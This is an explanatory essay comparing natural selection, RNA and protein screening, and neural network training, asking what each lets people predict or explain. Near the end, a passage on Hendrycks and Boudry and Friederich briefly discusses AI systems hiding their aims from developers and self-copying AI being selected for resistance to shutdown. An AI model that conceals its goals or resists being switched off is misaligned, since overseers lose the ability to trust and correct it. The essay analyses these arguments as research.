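# Predicting and explaining what selection produces: evolution, screening and machine learning

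## What selection without design is, and what there is to predict

Selection without design produces a working system by generating or adjusting variants and keeping what scores better, without anyone specifying how the system should work inside. Natural selection works this way, as do the laboratory screens chemists use to find useful molecules and the training of the neural networks behind current AI systems. When a person runs the search, they choose how variants are scored. The practical questions are how much of the result anyone can predict before the search runs, and how much anyone can explain afterward.

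Sorting a list of numbers shows the contrast with ordinary programming. To turn 8, 3, 5 into 3, 5, 8, a programmer can write a program that finds the smallest number not yet used, copies it to the output, and repeats until nothing is left. The programmer can state the purpose of each line, and a reader can tell what the program will do with a list of any length. The alternative is to give unsorted lists to a neural network, which is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, and adjust those numbers until it outputs the lists in order. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, did this with lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50, without telling the network how to sort. When they examined the trained network, they found that two of its "attention heads" (components that fetch information from elsewhere in the list) handled numbers of different sizes,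 each copying forward the numbers in its own stretches of the range.

### Variation, testing and retention

In 1970 Richard Lewontin gave a standard statement of the loop in biology, listing three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, restates these conditions without requiring parents or offspring: something varies, some states last longer than others, and each new state stays close enough to the previous one for gains to add up.

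The last condition is the one that separates selection from guessing. Arthur takes up an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, a combination lock with 23 letter wheels that opens on a single phrase. Someone who spins every wheel afresh once a second has one chance in 26^23 each time, and can expect to wait about 10^25 years. If each wheel stays put once it lands on its right letter, the wait falls to about ten minutes, because the expected number of spins is then at most 23 × 26, or 598. (Evolution has no target phrase. The lock only measures how long a search takes to reach something improbable.)

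Bacteria in a flask are probably the simplest living case. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes an experiment that Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* in a sugar solution. Every day someone moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the cells multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.7 generations, until the sugar runs out. Mutations supply the variation. No one chooses which cells to move, but cells that multiply faster make up more of the next day's 1%. The selection criterion, meaning the measured quantity that determines what stays, is therefore fitness, which is roughly how well a strain multiplies in competition with its ancestor. The experiment has passed 80,000 generations, according to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*.

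Chemists use a similar process to select molecules. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter that folds into a shape, and some shapes stick to a given target. Gold (2015), in *SELEX*, recalls how his student Craig Tuerk took a piece of viral RNA with a loop of eight letters, made every possible version of the loop (4^8, or 65,536), and selected the ones that bound to a particular enzyme. This produced two sequences, the natural one and another that differed from it at four of the eight positions.

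Later searches, for RNAs that bind or that speed up a reaction, start from random pools too large to examine one sequence at a time. Higgs and Muller (2025), in *Principles of in vitro selection of ribozymes from random sequence libraries*, cite a pool with about 1.6 × 10^14 different sequences. In each round, experimenters test the pool, then recover and copy the sequences that pass. Most of the experiments they review enriched the successful sequences between 20-fold and 1,000-fold per round. At 100-fold, a sequence that starts as one part in 10^14 needs about seven rounds to take over. Copying errors add new variants along the way, so the winning sequence may not have been in the starting pool. Higgs and Muller stress that the experimenter doesn't need to know beforehand how an RNA might do the job.

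Machine learning uses a single neural network, which changes a little at a time, instead of the flask or the pool. The network's adjustable numbers are called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function and feeds them to the next layer. Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* describes training as a search over programs, since every setting of the weights is a different program and the set of all settings is the search space. The score is the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on the training task, so lower is better. For the sorting networks, the loss depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct next number: a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.99 gives 0.01.

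One could search by nudging all the weights at random and keeping any nudge that helped. With billions of weights, Cotra points out, that takes too many trials. Gradient descent instead calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every weight a little in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by one weight, w, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. With w = 1, the output is 2, and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss is −16. With a step size of 0.05, w moves to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76; the next step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.1. The steps shrink as w approaches 3, where the loss is zero. Arthur counts this as a form of cumulative selection, with the caveat that the variation is not blind, whereas mutation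 is. This difference affects how far evidence from evolution applies to training.

Training starts from random weights and usually takes its examples in random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so runs with different seeds are independent. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, used 100 seeds to train networks with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 numbers, varying only the starting weights. The networks sorted such lists perfectly, with a loss near zero. When the researchers switched off the second attention layer, accuracy didn't change in 74% of the networks but fell to about zero in the other 26%. Training with the same task, data and score had therefore produced two different ways of sorting.

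### The claim that AI systems are "grown"

Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a point he credits to his colleague Chris Olah. He compares training to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Developers likewise choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but "the exact structure which emerges is unpredictable and difficult to understand or explain". Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, made a similar comparison in September 2026, telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that "you're sort of growing it" and that developers are much less able to design a model's specific behaviours than those of traditional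 software.

Amodei's sentence makes two claims, one about prediction and one about explanation. A prediction in advance is a statement about the outcome, recorded before the search runs and precise enough to turn out wrong. An explanation describes the mechanism, meaning the internal parts and steps by which the system works. People usually give it afterwards, by taking the finished system apart. To explain the system in advance, someone would have to say which mechanism the search will find and why.

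We can sometimes explain what selection produced even though we could not have predicted it. Only one of Lenski's twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the first day, and it took about 31,000 generations. Lenski can explain why this is hard. A stretch of DNA has to move so that the cell makes the right transporter protein when oxygen is present, and efficient growth on citrate then needs other mutations too. This explains why the ability is rare, but nobody could have used it to predict which population would evolve it.

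Amodei also argues that because developers do not understand a model's internal mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict whether it will behave harmfully. How far that inference holds depends on what one is trying to predict.

### Four things to predict

The most obvious thing to predict is the score on which the search selects, such as how fit the bacteria will be in another 10,000 generations, how tightly the best RNA will bind, or how low the loss will go. A forecaster may care more about a named ability, which a person can specify and test whether or not the search rewarded it. An example is whether networks trained only on lists of 16 numbers can sort a list of 32. Others want to predict the mechanism, such as whether a sorting network will rely on one attention layer or two. A search can also produce traits that nobody listed, which are hard to forecast because no one has yet thought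 to ask about them.

The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues separate all four. Their scores were practically the same, but only the networks that used both layers went on to sort longer lists. The networks that used one layer also could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers, even a short one. Random lists of 16 almost never look like that, so the failure barely affected the loss. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solutions worked better on long lists, so it would not be safe to conclude that two layers are better in general.

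Being able to predict one result of selection does not imply being able to predict another. A dairy breeder can use a herd's milk records to predict roughly how much milk the next generation of cows will produce without knowing which genes will change.

Lenski's bacteria show the same split in more detail. A typical population gained about 70% in fitness over 50,000 generations, and two populations typically differed by only a few percent, so someone who had watched one population could have guessed another's fitness fairly well, but would have guessed wrong about citrate. In the populations with normal mutation rates, more than half of the protein-altering mutations fell in 2% of the protein-coding genes, but two populations hardly ever shared exactly the same mutation. Lenski says it is often unclear how the beneficial mutations help. Half of the populations also evolved a much higher mutation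 rate, which was not part of the selection criterion.

### What makes a prediction count

Someone has to record a prediction before the result is known, because a person who already knows the result can nearly always find a theory that leads to it. The prediction also has to be able to fail. "Training will find an efficient way to sort" is not a useful prediction, since both mechanisms that appeared could be called efficient.

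The requirement people most often forget is a baseline, a simple rule that the forecast has to beat. Because 74% of sorting networks rely on one layer, a forecaster who always answers "one layer" will be right 74% of the time. One who studies each network's starting weights and also scores 74% has shown no skill.

Lenski reports that his group fitted a power-law curve to only the early part of the fitness record, and it accurately predicted fitness in later generations. The curve rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling. The later measurements already existed, so leaving them out of the fit was a substitute for writing the forecast down first. An equally simple curve that levels off at a maximum fitted the data less well.

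Gatmiry and colleagues' results make it possible to test predictions of which mechanism a network will use. In the runs above, both layers started with random weights of the same typical size, 0.01. Raising the second layer's typical size to 0.013 made all 100 networks use both layers, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead made none of them do so. Anyone can now predict which mechanism will appear with a new seed at either setting, then train the network to check. The prediction would rest mostly on those earlier runs. The researchers suggest that a layer with larger starting weights takes shape sooner and may solve the task before the other contributes, but they call this explanation only plausible.

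## Deciding what evolution and screening can tell us about training

A finding about one kind of search carries over to another if it depends only on features that both have. Lenski's bacteria, for example, gained fitness ever more slowly, and we need to know why before we expect the same of training. Improvements may become rarer as any search goes on, in which case training should slow down too. But if the slowdown depended on strains competing in a flask, training need not slow down.

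### Four differences between the searches

Blind screening, evolution and gradient descent produce new variants in different ways. A blind screen draws each variant independently at random from the search space. Evolution copies existing variants with errors, and sexual species also mix the genes of two parents. Gradient descent adjusts the existing network.

Gradient descent also differs from evolution in that each step is calculated to reduce the loss, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help and selection filters them afterwards.

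The number of variants that exist at one time ranges from about 10^14 in an RNA pool to one in an ordinary training run. A population can carry several partial solutions at once, which compete and, in sexual species, combine, but neither can happen in a training run that has only one network.

The last difference is what carries over from one step to the next. Nothing carries over in a pure screen. RNA screens copy the survivors, so they resemble evolution after the first round. An animal passes on its genes, but most of what it learned is lost when it dies. A network in training keeps its weights, which hold whatever it has learned so far.

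### When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

Guidance looks like the biggest difference, but under some conditions it hardly changes where the search goes. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple form of mutation and selection follows, on average, the same path as gradient descent. Their procedure works on one network:

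1. Start with random weights and calculate the loss.
2. Add a small random number to every weight, drawing each from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Recalculate the loss. If it has not risen, keep the new weights. If it has risen by an amount ΔU, keep them with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old ones.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The number β controls how strict the selection is. At β = 0 every mutation survives, and as β increases, fewer harmful ones do.

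To see where the gradient comes from, consider one weight at a point where the loss has slope g. Mutations push the weight up or down equally often. All the downhill ones survive. An uphill mutation of size ε raises the loss by about gε, so it survives with probability of about 1 − βgε. Rejections therefore remove a little more uphill movement than downhill movement. Since half of all mutations go uphill and the average of ε² is σ², the imbalance comes to:

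average change per step = −(βσ²/2) × slope of the loss

This is the rule for gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. The pattern of rejections has the same effect as using the slope, although the procedure never calculates it.

The toy network from earlier had a single weight that started at 1, where the slope was −16, and had a best value of 3. With σ = 0.01 and β = 1, the formula gives an average move of 0.0008 per step toward 3. A single mutation typically moves the weight about 0.01 in either direction, so nobody could read the slope from a single step. But over 1,000 steps, the average moves add up to about 0.66, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave a scatter of about 0.26.

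If the procedure accepts only changes that do not raise the loss (β = ∞), the average step still points straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Engineers sometimes limit gradient descent steps in a similar way, called clipping.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the proof by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. For one network, with eight hidden layers and 7,489 adjustable numbers, they ran the strict version of the procedure 100 times from the same starting point and averaged each number over the runs. The averaged network was almost identical to the one gradient descent produced, and the individual runs were scattered around it. In another test, with looser selection, the individual runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs still followed it.

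The scatter matters because a species evolves only once, and developers usually train a large model only once. In Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks, chance differences in the starting weights were enough to determine whether a network sorted with one attention layer or two. Mutation noise could presumably do the same, and the average of a one-layer and a two-layer solution might not sort at all. So the equivalence supports conclusions about where a search tends to go from a given start, but much weaker ones about which of several solutions a single run will reach.

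The proof requires mutations small enough that the loss changes almost linearly across each one. The required size depends on the network and the task, but experimenters can find it by shrinking the mutations until the results, corrected for slower learning, stop changing. The procedure can still learn with larger mutations, though along a different path, but with very large ones it doesn't learn in any reasonable time.

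The proof also assumes a single network with a fixed layout and a loss that depends only on the weights. Whitelam and colleagues exclude mutations that rewire the network and populations that exchange information, so the result does not cover recombination. It also does not cover changing environments, where the same weights would score differently at different times. Ordinary training departs from the proof in a smaller way. It usually estimates the slope from a small batch of examples, so its noise depends on the data, whereas the mutation noise is equally strong in every direction.

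Mutation is also a very inefficient way to follow the gradient. For the 7,489-number network under strict selection, the formulas imply that each step has about 150 times as much random movement as downhill movement. This agrees with Cotra's point that random nudging takes too many trials in large networks.

The difference between evolution's blind steps and gradient descent's calculated ones mostly affects speed, as long as the steps are small and the score stays fixed. If a biologist shows that a population can get stuck where no small mutation improves fitness, the same reasoning applies to gradient descent. A finding that depends on sex, large genetic rearrangements or a shifting climate needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to training.

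### What random guessing finds

Blind screening, unlike evolution, has no inheritance. Guess-and-check applies it to neural networks by drawing all the weights at random, testing whether the network fits the training data, and drawing again if it doesn't. The experiment isolates what gradient descent contributes, though it is not a practical way to build a useful model. If networks found by guessing work as well on new data as trained ones, then the path of the search matters little, and one could learn about trained networks by studying random ones that fit the training data.

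The claim that guessing works this well is known as the volume hypothesis. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up far more of the search space than those that don't. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) recounts the early evidence. Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported that guess-and-check generalized about as well as gradient descent and improved with wider networks. Peleg and Hein (2024) then found confounding factors in those experiments. In their own tests, guess-and-check generalized worse than gradient descent, and widening the network helped only gradient descent.

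These experiments had to be tiny. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, each with two possible answers. If every set of answers were equally likely, a random network would get all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion draws. Random networks produce simple patterns more often than complicated ones, which can improve the odds, but plain guessing is infeasible with hundreds of examples and ten possible answers.

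Alexander and colleagues made the problem simple enough for proofs. Their task, matrix factorization, is to recover a hidden table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has entries. This is possible only if the table has a simple structure. In the simplest case, called rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the top row begins 2, 4 and the second row begins with 3, its next number must be 6. The network is a chain of weight matrices, and their product is its guess at the table. Depth is the number of matrices in the chain, and width is the size of the layers between them.

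They proved that as width increases, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the measurements. In a very wide random network, the entries of the table are practically independent of each other, so knowing that three of them are 2, 4 and 3 does little to determine the fourth. Earlier researchers had proved that gradient descent, at least in a two-layer version, recovers the table at any width if it starts from small weights.

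Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so most of the deep random networks that fit the measurements also get the missing entries right. The chance that such a network gets them wrong falls at least as fast as 1/depth.

Both theorems have restrictions. The depth theorem covers only rank-one tables and networks that only multiply, and it rescales the random weights in a way the width theorem does not. The width theorem also fixes in advance how closely the network must fit the measurements, and requiring a closer fit at each width might make guess-and-check work. Experiments on tables of five rows and five columns, with 15 measurements, agreed with both theorems. These results show that guessing can be much worse than training, but they are not enough to predict how a large language model would behave.

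In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the conflicting studies had used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues (2026) used many more. Yang and colleagues estimated how common each kind of network is with a method from molecular physics, and their results mostly supported the hypothesis.

Pakman and colleagues examined the range in between, using networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing and whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They explored the weight settings with a random walk rather than by guessing. The walk flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They used the record of the walk to estimate how many weight settings give each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

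With 30 digits to learn from, the most common kind of network that fitted all of them scored 28.5% on new digits, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 300 the scores were 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 they were 75.0% and 88.5%. For a deeper network, however, the gap on digits widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples, and gradient descent led by at least five points in every comparison at 600. The results fit the idea that the search method matters less as data accumulate, but they do not show that it ever stops mattering. The researchers also caution that two-valued weights differ from those of typical networks.

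*Estimating the probability of sampling a trained neural network at random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) addresses the separate question of how improbable a trained network is under random sampling. Pakman and colleagues point out that the paper uses "volume" for the region of weight settings with low training error, whereas the volume hypothesis concerns how well the networks in such a region do on new data. If a random draw lands in the region with probability p, guess-and-check needs about 1/p draws on average. An estimate of p therefore indicates how much work gradient descent saves, but it doesn't show whether guessing would have found an equally good network.

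A related probability, how often a random draw computes the true rule, does bear on that. Pakman and colleagues summarize an argument about it from Berchenko (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2024). Suppose the true rule comes up once in a million draws. Guess-and-check will then try, on average, no more than about a million networks before it stops. A network that gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong passes 32 of them only once in 4.3 billion tries, so one is unlikely to pass in that many draws. But if the true rule came up once in 10^20 draws, billions of these useless networks would pass the same test first. More examples would rule them out, which may partly explain why the gap between guessing and training shrinks with data.

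A guessing experiment with few examples probably understates how well a trained network will do on new data. With more examples it becomes a better guide, though this depends on the network's width and depth.

### Using machine learning to explain evolution

Biologists can also borrow from machine learning. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, uses results about neural networks to explain how evolution could produce solutions that work in conditions no ancestor met. For example, a nervous system might recognize only the outline of a rattlesnake, or snakes in general.

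Very large networks can predict new data well, although statisticians long expected a model with more adjustable numbers, or weights, than data points to memorize its data, including the noise. As the number of weights increases, the error on new data first falls, then climbs to a peak where the network has just enough weights to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. At the peak, essentially only one solution fits the data, including its noise. With more weights, many solutions fit equally well, and gradient-based training tends to find the simpler ones.

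Frank matches the connections through which genes regulate each other to a neural network's weights, past environments to the training data, natural selection to the training algorithm, and new environments to the test data. He concludes that organisms with more complex gene regulation should have more general solutions, so yeast should generalize more than bacteria, and multicellular organisms more than single cells. Because very large neural networks can pass through a brittle phase of memorizing before they generalize, he expects recently evolved circuits to be more brittle than old ones.

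Frank presents no new data, so his predictions remain untested, and testing them would require a measure of generalization that is fair to both yeast and bacteria. His argument also depends on evolution favouring the simpler solutions among those that fit. Whitelam and colleagues' equivalence partly supports this where mutations are small and conditions stable. But Frank attributes generalization to the number of regulatory connections, and in Alexander and colleagues' tables, extra width made guessing worse while gradient descent still worked. So extra parts may help only if the search moves among the solutions in the right way.

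### Whether the genome corresponds to the weights

So far the comparison has treated a genome as the equivalent of a model's weights. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this is the wrong match for animals that learn. The "sharp left turn" is a forecast that AI systems will suddenly gain general abilities and that the methods that kept them safe will stop working. Its supporters point to humans, who developed science and industry in a tiny fraction of the time evolution took to produce them.

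In Pope's account, evolution selects among learning processes. Genes set up a brain, which then learns throughout its lifetime. A brain that makes two updates per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Other animals lose nearly all of this learning at death, but human culture saves some of it. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, the human leap happened because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost.

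Training has no such bottleneck, because gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce the model's behavior and keeps the result of every step. Pope argues that to reproduce the human leap, developers would have to build a learning process inside the training process, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer one, and delete what it learned after every outer step. He says this would be a terrible way to gain capability. He allows that AI could progress very fast by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or producing their own training data, but he thinks people should judge those routes on evidence from AI.

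Pope also objects to using human behaviour as an example of a trained system that fails in new conditions. People who cite the difference between our ancestors' behaviour and ours treat the ancestral world as training and the modern world as deployment, but people alive today learned their habits in the modern world. On his view, ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs on different data, so comparing them cannot show how one trained network will respond to unfamiliar inputs.

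Both objections rest on what is inherited, and they seem right about the particular inferences they target. They leave open whether the analogy is useful for anything else. Participants in a forum exchange, *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, argued about exactly this. One of them listed parallels:

- Species that adapt to a narrow niche do badly elsewhere, and networks can fit their training data too closely.
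- Species lose organs they no longer need, and networks trained on a second task often lose the parts that served the first.
- Antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to normal ones when there is no antibiotic, and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs generally perform worse overall.
- Mutation rates and the step size of gradient descent both have a broad range that works best, with worse results on either side.

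The list also suggested, more tentatively, that language models resemble evolved brains because they can learn from the text in front of them while their weights stay fixed. The weights would then correspond to the genome again, and what a model learns from one text would correspond to lifetime learning. This would not restore the huge imbalance that Pope's explanation of the human leap depends on, because reading one text takes far less computation than training did.

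The main objection in the exchange was that people had found these parallels after they already knew both facts. The objector granted that evolution is a better guide to networks than a car or a rock, but thought that a little knowledge of deep learning makes the analogy redundant. The objector considered the brain a better source because researchers had taken ideas from it that then worked in networks, such as replaying stored experiences during learning, and knew of no such case for evolution.

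Participants also disagreed about which solutions evolution and training find easily. A single mutation can set off a long chain of chemical and developmental steps without further changes to the genome. A network has to compute its answer in relatively few consecutive steps, so training tends to produce shallow circuits. Someone who applies a geneticist's idea of simplicity to networks may therefore expect the wrong mechanism. Another participant asked whether gradient descent affects the result much, compared with the way weights translate into behaviour. That depends on whether the volume hypothesis holds, and Pakman and colleagues' figures suggest that the answer changes with the amount of data.

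The objector has the stronger case on prediction. Nobody recorded the parallels in advance, and some are so broad that they could hardly have failed. One participant suggested that a clever person could have predicted from biology that the step size should shrink during training, because complex organisms have lower mutation rates, but nobody cited an example of someone doing so. The parallels can still suggest experiments. A biologist could pick an evolutionary finding that no one has checked in networks, write down what it implies, and test it.

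### Natural and artificial selection

Selection also acts on finished AI systems, since developers decide which models to release, copy or abandon, and customers choose among them. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this process meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He concluded that advanced AI systems will probably become selfish and seek dominance, because natural selection usually favours such traits.

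Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that Lewontin's conditions may hold but deny that selfishness follows from them. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and differ in how many puppies they have, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a definition broad enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

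Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's method of ranking cases of evolution as more or less typical along several dimensions. AI development is atypical on most of them. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, companies copy ideas from each other's products, and people foresee some of the effects of what they choose. They think the deciding question is who controls reproduction, and they regard AI systems as domesticated as long as people control it. Domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

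One objection is that competition may force companies to accept dangerous systems that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became safer in a competitive market because passengers and regulators demanded safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and ways to fail.

Training is also opaque, and one could argue that developers who do not understand what they are choosing are selecting blindly after all. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked for most of history without knowing how heredity works. But their own example gives less reason for reassurance, because some potato varieties turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The breeders controlled which plants reproduced, but that did not protect them from a trait they were not testing for, and the same could happen to developers.

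A capable system might also work out how people choose between models and hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich respond that a system with something to hide must already be selfish, so selection for hiding cannot explain how it became selfish. This answers an argument from natural selection but, as they acknowledge, doesn't rule out deceptive systems that arise in some other way.

They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves with variation and without human control, and competed for computing power over many generations, selection would favour whatever helped them persist, including resistance to being switched off.

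The table applies these comparisons to the inferences people most often draw. Each inference depends on a difference between the searches, listed in the middle column.

| Inference | Difference it depends on | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation with selection and gradient descent lead to similar networks | Guided or unguided steps | Yes, on average, for small changes to one network with a fixed score (Whitelam and colleagues). No proof for large mutations, recombination or changing environments |
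| Random networks that fit the data generalize like trained ones | Inheritance between steps | Partly. The gap is large with little data and generally shrinks with more (Pakman and colleagues). Width can widen it and depth can close it (Alexander and colleagues) |
| Large networks generalize well, so organisms with complex gene regulation do too | How the search moves among solutions that fit equally well | Untested (Frank) |
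| Human abilities leapt ahead, so AI abilities will leap during training | Whether learning survives each step | No, because training keeps what it learns (Pope). Other causes of fast progress remain possible |
| Modern humans behave unlike their ancestors, so a trained network will change its behaviour on new inputs | Whether the system learned afresh in the new conditions | No. The network needs its own test |
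| Resistance to attack costs bacteria fitness, so it will cost networks accuracy | Where variants come from, and how many coexist | As a hypothesis to test on networks |
| Natural selection favours selfish animals, so market selection will favour selfish AI | Who controls copying | Not while people control it and select against selfishness. It would if systems copied themselves and competed (Boudry and Friederich) |

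## Forecasting the quantity that is selected

Breeders, chemists and AI developers can often forecast the score they select on by measuring how it has responded to selection so far and assuming that it will keep responding the same way. They can do this without knowing how the winning system will work and without evidence from another kind of search. The forecasts fail when the response changes.

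### Breeding

Breeders predict the result of one round of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the difference between the average of the parents a breeder chooses and the average of the whole population. R is the response, the difference between the offspring's average and the average of their parents' whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of S that carries over to the offspring. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) defines it as the additive genetic variance divided by the total variance. Variance measures how much a trait varies among individuals, and the additive part comes from gene effects that add up, so parents pass them on predictably.

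Suppose a herd averages 100 on some trait and the breeder keeps parents that average 110, so S is 10. If h² is 0.4, R is 4, and the next generation should average 104. The other six points disappear because they came from advantages that parents don't reliably pass on, such as better feed or a lucky combination of genes.

Breeders can estimate h² from how closely relatives resemble each other, or from the response to earlier rounds of selection. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* describes ten generations of selection on a small weed, *Arabidopsis*. The researchers compared each selected population with a control population, plotted the accumulated response against the accumulated selection differential, and took the slope as the heritability. According to *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, heritability describes one trait in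 one population at one time, so a breeder who moves a herd to a different farm may need a new estimate.

The equation strictly covers only the first generation. Selection makes some gene variants more common, which changes the variance and therefore h². An exact forecast for later generations would require the effect and frequency of every gene involved. Breeders avoid needing these details by using the infinitesimal model, which assumes infinitely many genes with effects so small that selection hardly changes the frequency of any one of them. Hill calls the model biologically unrealistic but finds that it usually works. In his group's experiments on mice, it fitted selection for food intake rather poorly in one line, but fitted another experiment very well through a fourfold change in body fat. Fitness-related traits such as fertility are a more regular exception, because selection generally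 lowers them faster than it raises them.

The best-known long-term test began in Illinois in 1896, when breeders started selecting maize for the oil and protein content of its kernels. The original maize had 4–6% oil and 8–12% protein. After 100 generations, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize*, the lines selected for higher content reached 20% oil and 32% protein, and the lines selected for lower content fell to 1% oil and 4% protein.

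The high lines were still responding after 100 generations, but the low lines had stopped. The high-oil line had gained about 0.15 percentage points per generation on average. If the low-oil line had fallen at the same rate, its oil content would have been negative after about 33 generations. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the halt in the low-oil line to the limits of measurement, and the halt in the low-protein line to the plant's physiology. Neither line had run out of genetic variation. When the experimenters reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, both responded quickly.

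The high lines could keep increasing because so many genes contribute. Hill cites an analysis that attributed the 17-percentage-point gap in oil content between the lines to about 50 regions of the genome, each accounting for no more than about 0.3 points. Mutation also supplies new variation. Under the infinitesimal model, the variation present at the start can eventually yield about 2N times the response of an early generation, where N is the effective number of breeding individuals. Some modern cattle breeds have an effective size of about 100, so their limit would be around 200 times an early generation's gain, before counting new mutations. Multiplying R by the number of generations is therefore more reliable for the next ten generations than for the next thousand, and a forecaster has to check separately for physical limits such as zero oil.

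In 2009 US researchers predicted the genetic merit of dairy bulls from records of their ancestors, without using data from the bulls' daughters, then compared the predictions with how much milk the daughters gave. The method had an expected accuracy of 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and achieved 0.32. Adding thousands of genetic markers raised the expected accuracy to 0.69 and the achieved accuracy to between 0.56 and 0.58. The markers nearly doubled the accuracy even though most of them only identify a stretch of DNA, not what any gene does. Predicting the average of a herd is easier than ranking individual bulls, because random differences in which genes each animal inherits mostly average out.

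### Molecular screening

SELEX (systematic evolution of ligands by exponential enrichment) is the repeated screening of RNA or DNA for ligands, molecules that bind to a target. The pool typically starts with about 10^15 random sequences, according to *Secondary Structure Libraries for Artificial Evolution Experiments*. In each round, chemists mix the pool with the target, often fixed to beads, wash away the sequences that don't stick, and copy the ones that do.

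The quantity to forecast is the share of the pool that binds. It is easiest to work with the odds, meaning the number of binders for each non-binder:

odds after r rounds = starting odds × (enrichment per round)^r

If one sequence in 10^10 binds and each round multiplies the odds by 100, the odds reach 1 to 10,000 after three rounds and 1 to 100 after four. After five rounds the odds are even, so half the pool binds, and after six rounds 99% does. Someone who checked only the first three rounds would find almost no binding sequences, even though each round multiplied the odds by the same factor.

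The enrichment factor is the chance that a binder survives a round divided by the chance that a non-binder does. If half the binders survive and 0.5% of the non-binders stick to the beads by accident, the factor is 100. If 5% of the non-binders stick, the factor falls to 10, and the same pool needs ten rounds before binders are as common as non-binders. Binders also differ in how strongly they bind. *Prediction of protein–ligand binding affinity from sequencing data with interpretable machine learning* models each sequence separately, multiplying its concentration every round by a factor that depends on its binding strength.

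A chemist can change the factor by changing the amount of target. A small amount favours strong binders because sequences have to compete for it. But *Inside the Black Box*, a review of SELEX methods, warns that so few copies of the rarest strong binders then survive that they can easily be lost during copying. *Influence of Target Concentration and Background Binding on In Vitro Selection* (Wang, Rudzinski and colleagues, 2012) notes that the procedure can fail to produce any good binder. *Aptamer Bioinformatics* describes a model by Wang and colleagues in which the best amount of target rises from round to round when there is accidental sticking, whereas chemists generally reduce the amount. The simple formula assumes that the factor is constant and that every binder has enough copies to survive, but real screens often meet neither condition.

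In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) applied the approach to proteins. They made 6 × 10^12 random proteins, each a chain of 80 amino acids, and selected the ones that bound ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. Chemists can't copy a protein directly, so Keefe and Szostak kept each one attached to the RNA that encoded it. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that 6.2% of the pool bound ATP after eight rounds. The binders belonged to four families, which appeared unrelated to each other and to any known protein.

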